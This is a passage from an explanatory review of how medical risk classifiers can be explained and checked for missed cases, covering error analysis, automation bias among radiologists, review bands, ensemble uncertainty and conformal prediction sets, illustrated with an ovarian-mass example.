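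The four patients don't match the general patterns in the text very well either. Nasrin and colleagues write that true positives relied mostly on high HbA1c, high glucose and advanced age. In their true-positive example, HbA1c and age both lowered the score, and glucose accounted for nearly all of the increase. They write that other risk factors made only minor contributions in false negatives, but age added 1.03 to the score of their example patient.

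One patient's case can show what an explanation looks like, but not what a group of errors has in common. The abstract reports that the model detected 95.7% of people with diabetes. The detailed test results after calibration give only 68%, with about 538 of 1,696 people with diabetes missed and about 8 false alarms among 17,534 people without it. Explaining a different one of the 538 missed cases might have suggested a different reason for the errors.

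An earlier study, *Explainable machine learning model for predicting spontaneous bacterial peritonitis in cirrhotic patients* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2021), used the same format for an infection of the fluid that collects in the abdomen in cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver. Its six-input model used blood tests such as total protein and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Hu and colleagues drew four force plots, one for each outcome. They wrote that the plots let a reader "intuitively judge" that the first patient had the infection, and that patient did have it. The model also predicted an infection for the fourth patient, who didn't have one, so a reader who judged that plot the same way would have been wrong.

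The reference score makes these plots harder to read. The bars start from 49%, although only 40% of patients in the validation group had the infection. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the model overestimated the risk. The threshold was 30.6%, so the model could predict an infection even when the blue bars outweighed the red ones, as happened with patient D's false alarm.

Based on the published sensitivity and specificity, the model missed about 13 infections and raised about 146 false alarms among the 448 validation patients. The two force plots for errors therefore represent groups of very different sizes. To learn what usually causes a false alarm, a developer would need the explanations for all 146 and for uninfected patients who scored just below the threshold.

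### Wrong data and wrong labels

The explanation of a single error can still be useful if the reader has information that the classifier lacked. Suppose B's HE4 was raised, but a transfer error recorded it as normal. Her explanation would list "normal HE4, −0.6", and a doctor who compared it with the laboratory report would see the mistake. With the correct value, her log-odds would be 0 and her score 0.50, well above the threshold. The doctor could make the same check before anyone knew the diagnosis.

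Sometimes the classifier is right and the recorded outcome is wrong. This is fairly unlikely in the ovarian study because pathologists examined every tumour. Nasrin and colleagues used a public dataset without full documentation of how its creators decided who had diabetes, so it is hard to tell whether a patient counted as a "false positive" was really healthy.

Outcome labels can also depend on assumptions. In *Prediction of recovery from multiple organ dysfunction syndrome in pediatric sepsis patients*, Fan, Klatt and colleagues (2022) predicted whether children with a severe infection and several failing organs would recover within a week. If a measurement needed to assess an organ was missing, they assumed it was normal. A child with an incomplete record could therefore be labelled as recovered while still seriously ill, which would make a correct prediction of no recovery look like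 an error.

The labels were even less certain in *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival* (Zamanzadeh, Feng and colleagues, 2024). The model estimates whether a severely ill patient should start a slow, continuous form of dialysis. Zamanzadeh and colleagues labelled all 1,562 patients in a comparison group as people who should not receive the treatment, simply because they had not received it. Of these patients, 242 died in hospital, and Zamanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that some might have benefited from the treatment, though they expect the number to be small. If the model recommended treatment for one of them, the analysis would count a false positive even though the recommendation might have been right.

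An explanation can help a reviewer decide which records to reopen, for example when several strong, independent findings contradict the recorded outcome, but it can't establish which label is correct.

### Grouping errors by their explanations

Developers with hundreds of errors to review need a way to sort them. In *Learning from failure*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2022) built a tool that groups errors by the inputs that pushed the score in the wrong direction. It selects the inputs that lowered the score for a false negative and those that raised it for a false positive. For each input, the tool then counts the errors it affected and averages its values and contributions. A patient can appear in several groups because more than one input may have pushed her score the wrong way.

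Li and colleagues applied the tool to a model that predicted which emergency patients with sepsis would need intensive care. The model misclassified 262 of 2,307 test patients, with 143 false negatives and 119 false positives. Not having a blood gas test on admission lowered the model's score in 52 of the false negatives, and having one raised it in 55 of the false positives. Missing information about ethnicity raised the score in 88 of the false positives.

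These results could mean that the model uses shortcuts, which are patterns in hospital records that help predict the outcome without measuring the disease. Doctors tend to order a blood gas test for patients who already look very ill, so the model's predictions may partly reflect their suspicion. If another hospital tested everyone, the model's scores there could be too high. A missing entry for ethnicity probably reflects how staff registered the patient. A developer could retrain the model without these inputs to see whether its errors change.

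The counts alone don't show that the inputs are misleading, and Li and colleagues report no comparison with correct predictions. Blood pressure lowered the score in 129 of the 143 false negatives, with an average minimum of 121, which is normal. Normal blood pressure presumably also lowered the scores of many patients who didn't need intensive care. For B, the tool would select her normal HE4 and her age as the sources of the error. But 82 of 100 women with her values have benign masses, and both inputs pushed their scores in the right direction.

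Developers can also treat a patient's contributions as a vector, like the ones used to find similar cases, and let a program cluster patients whose vectors are close together. Unlike raw data, the contributions are all on the same scale, so it makes no difference whether the database records age in years or decades. The clusters should include correct predictions as well as errors. Twenty missed cancers in a cluster of 30 women without an alert would be alarming, but 20 in a cluster of 500 might be fewer than expected from the scores.

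### Patient groups with too many errors

Errors can also concentrate in a group that doctors already recognise, such as newborns. Fan and colleagues tested whether certain ages, bacteria and sites of infection were more common among the errors than among all patients with the same true outcome. A positive result meant recovery, so a false positive was a child who was predicted to recover but did not, and a false negative was a child who recovered despite the opposite prediction. Children aged 5 to 9 made up 16.6% of the patients who did not recover but 25.7% of the false positives. Premature newborns made up 31.2% of the patients who recovered but 50.0% of the false negatives.

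Fan and colleagues infer that the model tends to give older children a higher chance of recovery. The children who recovered were older, with a median age of 16.6 months compared with 1.75 months for the others, so the higher scores don't necessarily exaggerate older children's chances. A model that uses age correctly will give older children higher scores, so those who don't recover will appear more often among the false positives. To find out whether this model uses age correctly, developers would have to check its calibration separately in each age group.

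Results for small groups require particular caution. The largest relative increase, 145.5%, was for infections with the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae*, whose share rose from 1.1% to 2.7%. But 1.1% of the 138 cases without recovery is only one or two cases.

### Decision trees that predict errors

Testing groups one at a time can miss combinations, such as older patients with a particular laboratory result. An error-predicting tree searches for such combinations automatically. In a preprint of the dialysis study with the same title, Zamanzadeh, Feng and colleagues (2023) describe using a program called Mealy, which trains a second classifier to predict whether the first one will be right. The program first replaces each patient's diagnosis with the label "correct" or "incorrect". It then finds the input and cut-off that best separate the two labels, divides the patients there and repeats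 the search within each part. Each final group, or leaf, has its own error rate and a short description listing the cut-offs that lead to it.

In the published version, Zamanzadeh and colleagues compared this tree with SHAP on 3,282 patients. The ten inputs with the largest average SHAP contributions were largely the same for true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. These rankings omit the direction of the contributions, but they suggest that the model did not rely on different inputs when it was wrong. The tree highlighted different conditions, laboratory results and medicines than SHAP did. The two results are compatible because an input can strongly influence the score without being a good predictor of its errors.

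Zamanzadeh and colleagues also compared errors with correct predictions for patients who had the same true outcome. Ten inputs differed significantly between false negatives and true positives, and 36 differed between false positives and true negatives. Some were among the model's most influential inputs, which is expected because the model used them to give the two groups different results. The lists depend on the data and the model. In the preprint, which had a larger comparison group and an earlier version of the model, 71 and 52 inputs differed, respectively.

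A tree has the advantage of comparing errors with correct predictions of every kind, but it may only show the effect of the threshold. If a classifier is calibrated, a patient with risk p has a probability p of being a missed case if p is below the threshold, and a probability 1 − p of being a false alarm otherwise. In the ovarian-mass example, the expected error rate is 5% for women like A or C, 18% for women like B, 27% for women like E and 62% for women like D. A tree would probably single out women like D, who have a moderately high CA125 and a normal HE4. The clinic accepted those false alarms when it set the threshold at 0.30 to avoid missing cancers.

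Developers can separate such expected errors from a fault in the model by comparing the number of cancers in each leaf with the number its scores predict. Suppose a leaf contains 200 women without an alert, with scores of about 0.18. The model predicts about 36 cancers among them, and chance could easily produce anything from 25 to 47. If pathologists found 70, the scores would be too low for this group, and the developer should look for a missing input or a faulty measurement. Because the tree selects leaves with many errors, some will look bad by chance, so the developer should count the cancers again in new patients who fit the same description.

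## Missed cases when no alert is raised

Developers can analyse errors only after someone knows the diagnosis. When patient B came to the clinic, her doctor knew only that the system had raised no alert. If a system explains only its alerts, nothing on the screen prompts the doctor to look again.

### Silence and explicit negatives

Many alerting systems display nothing for patients below the threshold. Others display an explicit negative, such as "normal", "no findings" or "low risk". B's doctor would see a blank space in the first kind of system and might read "low risk" in the second, despite B's score of 0.18.

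Not raising an alert does no harm if the doctor assesses B as carefully as she would have without the classifier. She may be less careful if she has come to expect an alert for every patient who needs one. An explicit negative result can do more harm than no alert, because it gives her a reason to drop a suspicion she already had.

Software that marks suspicious areas on images falls between giving an explicit negative label and giving no output. A radiologist knows that the program has processed the mammogram, so she can take an unmarked breast as a negative result even without a label. Most experiments test either marks or explicit labels. They can't measure the full effect of the absence of an alert on a ward, because participants have to open every case, whereas a nurse may never open the record of a patient without an alert.

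### What readers do when the software misses

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, gave 60 mammograms to ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first worked unaided, then read the same images six weeks later with commercial software that marked any area scoring at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. The set deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy women for whom it raised a false alarm.

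In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to decide which of 90 patients needed a CT scan after a chest X-ray. A fictitious program explicitly labelled each X-ray "Normal" or "Abnormal". The researchers deliberately had it label four patients with cancer "Normal" and eight healthy patients "Abnormal".

| Study | Cancers the software missed: share the readers also missed, without → with software | Software's false alarms: share the readers also flagged, without → with software |
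|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues, marks on mammograms | 29% → 61% | 79% → 61% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, labels on chest X-rays | 3% → 21–33% | 51% → 81–86% |

In both experiments, readers missed far more cancers when the software had missed them. False alarms increased in one experiment, where the "Abnormal" label led radiologists to order more unnecessary scans, and decreased in the other, where mammogram readers flagged fewer healthy women than they had without the software.

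The mammogram result may reflect how readers searched the images. On the missed cancers, their eyes came to rest slightly less often with the software (0.44 times a second) than without it (0.47). The researchers, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), interpret this as less searching when the software failed to mark the right area. An earlier eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, found that radiologists with software support spent more time on marked areas and less on the rest of the breast. Their accuracy improved overall, but the same habit would make them more likely to miss a tumour outside the marks.

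The readers may also have simply become less willing to flag anyone in the second round, since they flagged fewer women in both groups. Everyone read without the software first, and no group read twice without it, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The scores beside the marks may also have mattered. In one healthy woman's case, shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the software made three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had flagged her without the software, but only two did with it. A score as low as 35 could easily have reassured them.

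The chest X-ray figures are imprecise because five radiologists and four cancers that the program missed give only 20 readings per condition, and the percentages are estimates from a statistical model. The radiologists missed 33% of these cancers when they believed that the program's result would stay in the patient's record and 27% when they believed that it would be deleted, a difference that could be due to chance. They missed 21% when the program also drew a box around the suspicious area on images it called abnormal. The boxes could not have pointed to the missed cancers, because the program had labelled those images "Normal". Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images and left the radiologists more attention for these, but the session with boxes always came last, so practice could also explain the improvement.

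Explicit negatives can also change how confident a reader feels. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, asked ten radiology residents to reassess mammograms with software output shown beside their own earlier ratings. In the 1,460 readings where the software reported no findings, residents lowered their level of suspicion 67 times, raised it 12 times, and changed only their confidence 200 times. Across the whole study, residents attributed 83% of confidence-only changes to trusting the software over their first judgement. The comparison standard was expert opinion rather than pathology, so nobody knows how many of the 67 reductions involved a real cancer.

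Experience may protect readers better against false alarms than against misses, because an expert can examine and reject a false mark but has no mark to check when the software misses a tumour. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false marks reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but made no difference to very experienced readers. The experienced mammogram readers, however, missed many more cancers when the software missed them.

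Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, provide the clearest case of readers adding nothing to the software's search. Two endoscopists read 249 videos from swallowed cameras, each reading about half with software and the rest without. They found 1,532 of 1,550 known lesions with the software and 1,339 without it. When using the software, they still watched the whole video but recorded only lesions it had already marked, so they caught none that it had missed.

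Readers can still overrule the software when it misses a finding. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bones, counted 76 occasions when most of the radiologists correctly disagreed with the software. On 52 of these, the software had missed a fracture. The count leaves out misses that most of the radiologists accepted, so it doesn't show how often they overruled a miss. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to correct a wrong first opinion when it came from software than when it came from a colleague. These readers had to give their own opinion on every case, which may be a better safeguard than asking a reader to glance at an existing result.

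### The Barrett's oesophagus study

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed how 22 endoscopists judged videos of it with and without software that laid a heat map over suspicious tissue. They attribute 20 of the 122 changes in diagnosis (16.4%) to over-reliance. These 20 changes made up 1.9% of all 1,034 decisions.

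In the published counts, the endoscopists were right at first and the software was wrong in 70 decisions, and they switched to the software's answer in 20 of them (29%). In another 240 decisions, they were wrong at first and the software was right, and they switched in 86 (36%). They therefore followed wrong advice that contradicted them almost as readily as right advice. The small difference between the two rates is uncertain because there were only 22 participants, but it doesn't suggest that they were good at telling right advice from wrong.

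Roser and colleagues write that over-reliance applied equally to false positives and false negatives, but they give no counts for either. Other figures in the study make an equal split doubtful. When the software misses a tumour, an endoscopist would normally see no heat map. A steady heat map accompanied 37.5% of the changes from right to wrong, and a flickering one accompanied 45.8%. If both percentages describe the same group of changes, only about one in six happened without a heat map.

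### What an explanation of a negative could contain

A system could explain every negative result as well as every alert. Four kinds of content seem worth considering for these explanations, and each can be tested against patient B's case.

| Content | What B's screen could show | Would it have exposed her cancer? |
|---|---|---|
| Findings sought and not found | HE4 not raised; ultrasound not assessed | Only if her doctor knew of a suspicious finding that the model lacked |
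| Missing or old inputs | Nothing missing; the date of each blood test | No |
| Features that pointed towards cancer but were outweighed | CA125 is twice the reference point of 35 | Possibly |
| Distance from an alert | Risk 0.18, threshold 0.30 | Possibly |

A list of absent findings mostly reassures the reader, so it should also include what the classifier did not analyse. The software that Cîrlig and colleagues tested analysed only ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, while the residents could also see three-dimensional images. A resident who read "no findings" needed to know that the software had not analysed the three-dimensional images.

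Showing which inputs are missing would not help B, who has all three, but it would help a woman who looked like B on the screen only because one of her inputs was missing. If the laboratory had never measured HE4, the display could give two scores, 0.18 if HE4 is normal and 0.50 if it is raised, and the doctor would know which test to order. Test dates matter for a similar reason. If B's CA125 result were two months old and the level had since doubled, her current values would match D's, which give a score of 0.38 and trigger an alert.

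The display would show B's CA125 as pointing towards cancer only if it compared her with women who have benign masses, rather than with the average woman at the clinic. The usual heat maps for scans can discard or exaggerate weak evidence, so the display would need one that does neither. If developers have found a group of patients whom the classifier often misses, the display could include a sentence warning of this.

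Showing the risk score itself might have helped B most. Neither B nor C receives an alert, so their doctors can't see that B's risk is 0.18 and C's is 0.05. A sentence such as "18 of 100 women with these results have cancer" might have led B's doctor to order another test. The same sentence would also be shown for the 82 women who don't have cancer.

### The cost of reviewing every negative

Reviewing all 886 people without an alert in the 1,000-patient example would uncover at most four missed cases, or about one per 220 reviews. At two minutes per person, the reviews would take nearly 30 hours. Wrongly suspecting 5% of the 882 healthy people would also add about 44 false alarms.

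Generating 886 explanations takes little effort, and most of the work is in reading them. A reasonable compromise is to make an explanation available for every negative prediction without requiring anyone to open it. A doctor who is already worried about a patient can then check which information the classifier used, but this doesn't help patients nobody is worried about.

### A second threshold

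A review band is a range of scores just below the alert threshold in which the system sends cases for a second look. Suppose a lower threshold in the same example would catch 95% of the ill patients and correctly leave out 80% of the healthy ones. The alerts and the band together would contain 19 ill and 196 healthy people. Of these, 16 ill and 98 healthy people already have alerts, which leaves 3 ill and 98 healthy people in the band. A reviewer would read 101 cases to find three misses, or about 34 per miss instead of 220. One missed case would remain among the other 785 people.

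For the ovarian masses, a band from 0.10 to 0.30 would include B and E but not C. Lowering the alert threshold to 0.10 would also flag B and E, but it would send both women to a cancer surgeon, whereas the band might lead only to an ultrasound or a repeat blood test. The lower limit can be set by the same rule as the alert threshold, with the harm of a review replacing the harm of a needless referral. If a review finds every cancer, a limit of 0.10 suits a clinic that considers a review about a quarter as harmful as a needless referral. Prediction sets with a separate error rate for each diagnosis can also limit misses.

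*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 cancers that radiologists had missed at screening. The software had given nine of them an intermediate score and one an elevated score, so reviewing every scan scored above "low" would have covered ten of the 18. But in seven of those ten, the software had marked the wrong part of the breast. A reviewer who checked only the marked area in those seven would probably have missed the cancer again, so the score would have been useful only as a reason to search the whole image.

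A band also includes healthy people. *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) reports that software produced significantly more recalls and false positives than radiologists did among women at intermediate risk. ITN (2025) quotes the researchers calling for urgent work on this group to avoid unnecessary recalls.

The burden of a false alarm depends on how quickly someone can dismiss it. Miyazono and colleagues set a very low threshold, which produced about 1,470 boxes per video, 63% of them false. The average reading time still fell from 17.9 to 13.7 minutes, presumably because an endoscopist can reject a box at a glance. In the mammography experiment, cases with at least four marks took 34 seconds, while those with none took 25. The researchers asked manufacturers to reduce misses without adding marks, which requires a better classifier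 because lowering the threshold adds marks.

Developers can make the band visible by giving doubtful findings a different symbol. The fracture software in Ziegner, Pape and colleagues (2025), *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, puts a question mark beside low-confidence findings. These made up 90% of its false positives, so a doctor has good reason to treat a question mark as a prompt to look more closely rather than as a diagnosis. Even when the researchers counted every question mark as a fracture, the software missed 60 of 936 fractures, and a band based on its marks could not have caught those.

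Reviewers can also choose cases by looking for disagreement. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three programs assessed 3,902 head scans for bleeding. Experts re-examined only the 385 scans that at least one of the five had called positive. They confirmed 176 bleeds, including eight that both radiologists had missed. This took a tenth of the work of reviewing every scan, but any bleed that all five missed would have remained undetected among the 3,517 scans they all called negative.

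### Showing what has changed since the last score

Some classifiers score the same patient repeatedly. A hospital might recalculate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whenever new measurements arrive. A patient missed early can then still be caught later, but the miss is hard to notice if the display shows only the latest score. Suppose the alert threshold is 0.30 and a patient scores 0.06 at 06:00, 0.12 at noon and 0.22 at 18:00. The system has raised no alert, and the latest score is the same as if the patient had been at 0.22 all day. But the odds have roughly doubled every six hours. If they double again, the score will reach about 0.36 at midnight and trigger an alert. A doctor who saw the trend at 18:00 could go to the bedside six hours before that alert.

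The display can also explain the rise by subtracting the earlier feature contributions from the current ones. In a linear model, the choice of reference group then doesn't matter, because both calculations use the same reference and it cancels out. Suppose B returns after three months with a CA125 of 105 instead of 70, while HE4 is still normal. Her score rises from 0.18 to 0.29, just short of an alert. Her log-odds rise by 0.58, all from CA125, whether the display compares her with all women at the clinic or only with those who have benign masses. Her doctor would still have to decide whether a 50% rise in CA125 is more than ordinary variation. It exceeds the limit of about 25% for healthy women under 50, but not the 63% for patients with stable cancer.

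A score can rise even when the patient's condition has not changed. For example, a program may assume that a test is normal until the laboratory reports a result. A high result then raises the score, although the patient may have been just as ill before it arrived. Ordering a test can also raise the score if the classifier treats test orders as a sign of illness. The display should therefore distinguish a measurement that has changed from one that is newly available.

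Displaying a patient's score trend won't help catch a missed case if nobody opens the screen, so a sharp rise would need to prompt a review even when the score remains below the alert threshold. Such prompts would cause more false alarms. If random variation had a 2% chance of triggering a prompt at each hourly score, and the scores varied independently, 62% of stable patients would have at least one false alarm within 48 hours. Successive scores are usually similar, so the real figure would probably be lower, but a hospital would need to measure it before switching the prompts on.

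Mammography offers some evidence that early signals exist. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* examined earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with breast cancer. In some, two programs had marked the site of the later cancer four years before the diagnosis. When radiologists reviewed these correctly marked images, they saw nothing or only a minimal, non-specific sign in 89% of them. One such mark would probably not have led to a biopsy. A second mark in the same place two years later might be more convincing, but researchers would first have to find out how often marks recur in women who never develop cancer.

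## Identifying borderline and unfamiliar cases

A review band picks out patients whose scores are just below the alert threshold, but a score can be doubtful for other reasons. Patients with the same data may have different diagnoses, equally good models may give the same patient different scores, or a patient may be unlike anyone in the training data. Each problem needs its own measurement, because a score that looks reliable by one measurement can be doubtful by another.

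### Four reasons for doubt

Patient E, with a score of 0.27, is the borderline case, and a repeat blood test could trigger an alert.

Patient D is hard to classify because some women with her results have cancer and others don't. No model that uses only CA125, HE4 and age can classify all of these women correctly. Telling them apart would require further information, such as an ultrasound scan.

Models give a patient different scores when the training data don't determine what the score should be. A hospital could train five equally accurate models on different samples of the same records and still get five different scores for E. Records from more women like her would bring the scores closer together, but they would not reduce overlap.

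An unfamiliar case can have a score that looks safe. Suppose a ten-year-old girl has a CA125 of 35 and a normal HE4. The formula subtracts 2.0 for her age and gives log-odds of −4, a risk score of 0.02. If everyone in the training data was an adult, this score is an extrapolation from women decades older. Ovarian cancers in children are also mostly of different types from those in adults, so the low score should not reassure her doctor.

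| Reason for doubt | Example | What a program can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Score near the threshold | E, at 0.27 | Smallest change that would flip the result |
| Overlap between ill and healthy patients | D, with cancer in 38 of 100 such women | Calibrated risk score, or the diagnoses of similar patients |
| Disagreement between models | E, if five models give her different scores | Spread of the scores |
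| Unlike the training data | The ten-year-old girl | Distance to the nearest training patients |

In their pathology review, Innani and colleagues similarly classify tissue slides as unstable if they are close to the decision boundary, ambiguous if the nearest training slides have conflicting labels, and out-of-distribution if no training slide resembles them. They recommend counterfactuals for unstable slides, prototypes for ambiguous ones, and trust scores, which use the distance to labelled neighbours, for out-of-distribution ones. Their division has no category for disagreement between models. The ambiguous category also covers two problems. The labels may conflict because the tissue doesn't determine the diagnosis or because the network represents different tissues as similar, and a better network would help only in the second case.

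Someone has to decide how far a case can be from its nearest neighbour before it counts as unfamiliar. With the vectors used earlier to find similar cases, the girl's nearest neighbour among patients A to D is B, at a distance of 3.2, while E's nearest neighbour is 1.0 away. Innani and colleagues recommend setting similarity limits separately for each institution and type of scanner, because a new scanner can shift all the images at once.

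B, whose cancer the classifier missed, could pass most of these checks. A repeat test would rarely change her result, and the training data may include many women like her. Only her risk score, 18 in 100, gives reason to doubt the result.

### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, usually on different random samples of the records or from different random starting weights. Its average serves as the risk score, and the spread shows how much the models disagree. Two ensembles could give E the same average for very different reasons:

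| | Scores for E | Mean | Standard deviation | Models above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreeing ensemble | 0.12, 0.19, 0.27, 0.35, 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 2 of 5 |
| Agreeing ensemble | 0.26, 0.27, 0.27, 0.27, 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.006 | 0 of 5 |

A doctor who sees only 0.27 can't tell which ensemble produced it. Developers often separate disagreement from overlap with entropy, a measure of how uncertain a probability p leaves the outcome:

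H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 bits when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 0.50. The entropy of the average score splits into two parts:

H(average score) = average of H(each model's score) + disagreement

The average entropy of the separate models' predictions represents overlap between classes, often called aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting it from the entropy of their averaged prediction gives the mutual information, which measures disagreement between the models and represents epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data could reduce.

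| | Total | Overlap | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreeing ensemble | 0.841 | 0.798 | 0.044 |
| Agreeing ensemble | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.0001 |

Disagreement makes up only 5% of the total entropy for the first ensemble, although two of its five models would refer E to a surgeon. A developer who sorted patients by total entropy would miss this disagreement, so the two parts of the entropy need separate limits. Entropy also does not depend on the alert threshold. D's score of 0.38 has an entropy of 0.96 bits, higher than E's 0.84, although E's score is closer to the threshold of 0.30.

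Ensembles are also unreliable at detecting unfamiliar cases. Five models trained on the same adult records could all give the ten-year-old girl a score of about 0.02, because none of them had data on children.

Language models often give an answer without a usable probability, so they need other measures of uncertainty. *Rethinking Correctness for Uncertainty Estimation in Clinical Prediction with Vision–Language Models* (Zhu, Liang and Zhu, 2026) tested four on 23,254 predictions about diagnoses, intensive-care conditions and where emergency patients went next. It reports how often a wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a right one, which would be 50% by chance. The results ranged from 25%, where right answers usually received the higher uncertainty score, to 67%, depending on the measure, the task and the method of marking answers.

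Changing only how answers were marked shifted some results by up to 15 percentage points. One marker, a language model, accepted 16 of 30 answers that human reviewers had judged invalid or undecided. The tested models were fairly small, with roughly 4 to 26 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. A hospital would still need to test an uncertainty measure on its own task before using it to decide which answers a doctor should check.

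### Building a prediction set

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a prediction set, a list of diagnoses that should contain the true one at a chosen rate. The usual version needs a calibration set, a group of patients with known diagnoses whom the developers did not use for training. Suppose the clinic has 99 such women and accepts an error rate of 10%. The procedure has four steps:

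1. For each woman, subtract the probability that the classifier gave her true diagnosis from 1. A woman with cancer and a risk score of 0.95 gets 0.05, and one with cancer and a risk score of 0.18 gets 0.82. A high number means that the classifier considered the truth unlikely.
2. Sort the 99 numbers from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply the number of women plus one by the desired success rate, and round up. Here 100 × 0.90 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest number. Let it be 0.75.
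4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose number would be no higher than 0.75. That means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.25.

| Patient | Probability of cancer | Probability of benign | Prediction set | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | cancer | cancer |
| B | 0.18 | 0.82 | benign | cancer |
| C | 0.05 | 0.95 | benign | benign |
| D | 0.38 | 0.62 | cancer, benign | benign |
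| E | 0.27 | 0.73 | cancer, benign | unknown |

The method works because, if a new woman comes from the same population as the 99, her number is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places in the order. In 90 of those places, it is within the cut-off and her set contains the true diagnosis. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, 2025) also gives an upper limit for this probability, the chosen rate plus 1/(n + 1). With 99 calibration cases, the coverage is therefore between 90% and 91%. This doesn't depend on the quality of the classifier, but a poor classifier will need larger sets to reach the same coverage.

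B's set contains only "benign", so her cancer is still missed. She is one of the patients whom the 10% error rate allows for.

When only two diagnoses are possible, a prediction set amounts to a review band. Every woman with a score from 0.25 to 0.75 has both diagnoses in her set, and the limits come from an error rate rather than the harm of each mistake. The method is more useful when many diagnoses are possible. Bhattacharyya and colleagues applied it to images of eight kinds of skin lesion with a target of 80%. Most sets contained one or two diagnoses, which would give a doctor a short list to investigate.

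### A separate error rate for cancer

Suppose 39 of the 99 women had cancer, including eight of the nine whose numbers exceeded the cut-off. The sets would then contain the true diagnosis for 59 of the 60 benign masses (98%) but only 31 of the 39 cancers (79%). Overall coverage would still be 90 out of 99, as intended, but eight of the nine errors would be missed cancers.

The clinic can prevent this by calibrating on the cancers alone. There are 39 of them, and (39 + 1) × 0.90 = 36, so the cut-off is the 36th smallest number. If that number is 0.85, "cancer" enters the set whenever its probability is at least 0.15, which adds it to B's set. The program can calculate a separate cut-off for "benign" from the other 60 women. Any "benign" cut-off from 0.38 to 0.94 would leave the five sets otherwise unchanged.

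The price is larger sets. Imagine 500 women, 100 with each patient's values, in a clinic where doctors decide every case whose set contains both diagnoses. If the scores are calibrated, the results would be:

| Rule | Women left to the doctors | Classifier's errors among the rest | Cancers missed among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier decides every case | 0 | 117 of 500 (23%) | 50 |
| One cut-off for both diagnoses | 200 | 28 of 300 (9%) | 23 |
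| Separate cut-off for cancer | 300 | 10 of 200 (5%) | 5 |

The separate cut-off sends another 100 women, those with B's values, to the doctors, and 18 of them have cancer. The classifier's error rate improves in both rows partly because it handles fewer difficult cases, so a developer should always report the error rate together with the number of cases the classifier refused. Whether patients benefit depends on what the doctors do with the difficult cases.

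A lower error rate also requires more cancer cases. For an error rate of 2%, the calculation gives 40 × 0.98 = 39.2, which rounds up to 40. There is no 40th smallest number among 39, so the program would have to include cancer in every set. With 39 cases, the lowest error rate that avoids this is 1 in 40, or 2.5%.

### What the coverage guarantee does not promise

The 90% is an average over patients. D's set is certain to contain the true diagnosis because it includes both possible diagnoses, while the set for women like B, "benign", is right for 82 in 100. Readers can easily mistake the average for a statement about one person. In *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Bellotti and Zhao (2025) write that a patient whose set contains two diseases at a 95% confidence level has one of the two with 95% probability. The guarantee doesn't support this because, as they explain later, it applies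 to the whole population and may fail in subgroups.

Bellotti and Zhao give the example of a system with a 90% coverage target that achieves 94% coverage for men but only 85% for women. Overall coverage is 89.5%, so the system appears to work. They also found uneven coverage in real skin images. Coverage was above the target for a common group, women up to 40 with an ordinary mole, and well below it for two less common groups with benign keratosis, a harmless growth.

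The usual remedy is Mondrian conformal prediction, which calculates a separate cut-off for each group, as the clinic did for cancer. It brought coverage in the skin test closer to the target but produced larger sets. It also gives no guarantee for groups the developers didn't define, and each further division leaves fewer calibration cases per group. If the clinic divided its 39 cancers equally between five age bands, each band would have about eight. Guaranteeing a 10% error rate takes at least nine, so cancer would be in every woman's set again.

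Coverage needs to be checked separately from set size. Bhattacharyya and colleagues present their method as a measure of fairness and plot set sizes by age and sex, but small sets can come from a classifier that assigns high probabilities to wrong diagnoses in a group. They also report, by age, how often the true diagnosis was one of the two most probable in the set (80–100%). This is closer to what a doctor needs, although it doesn't show whether each group reached the 80% coverage target.

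The 90% guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) points out that a hospital will probably calibrate only once and use the result for years. If the patients in that calibration set happen to be unusual, coverage can stay below 90% for all later patients.

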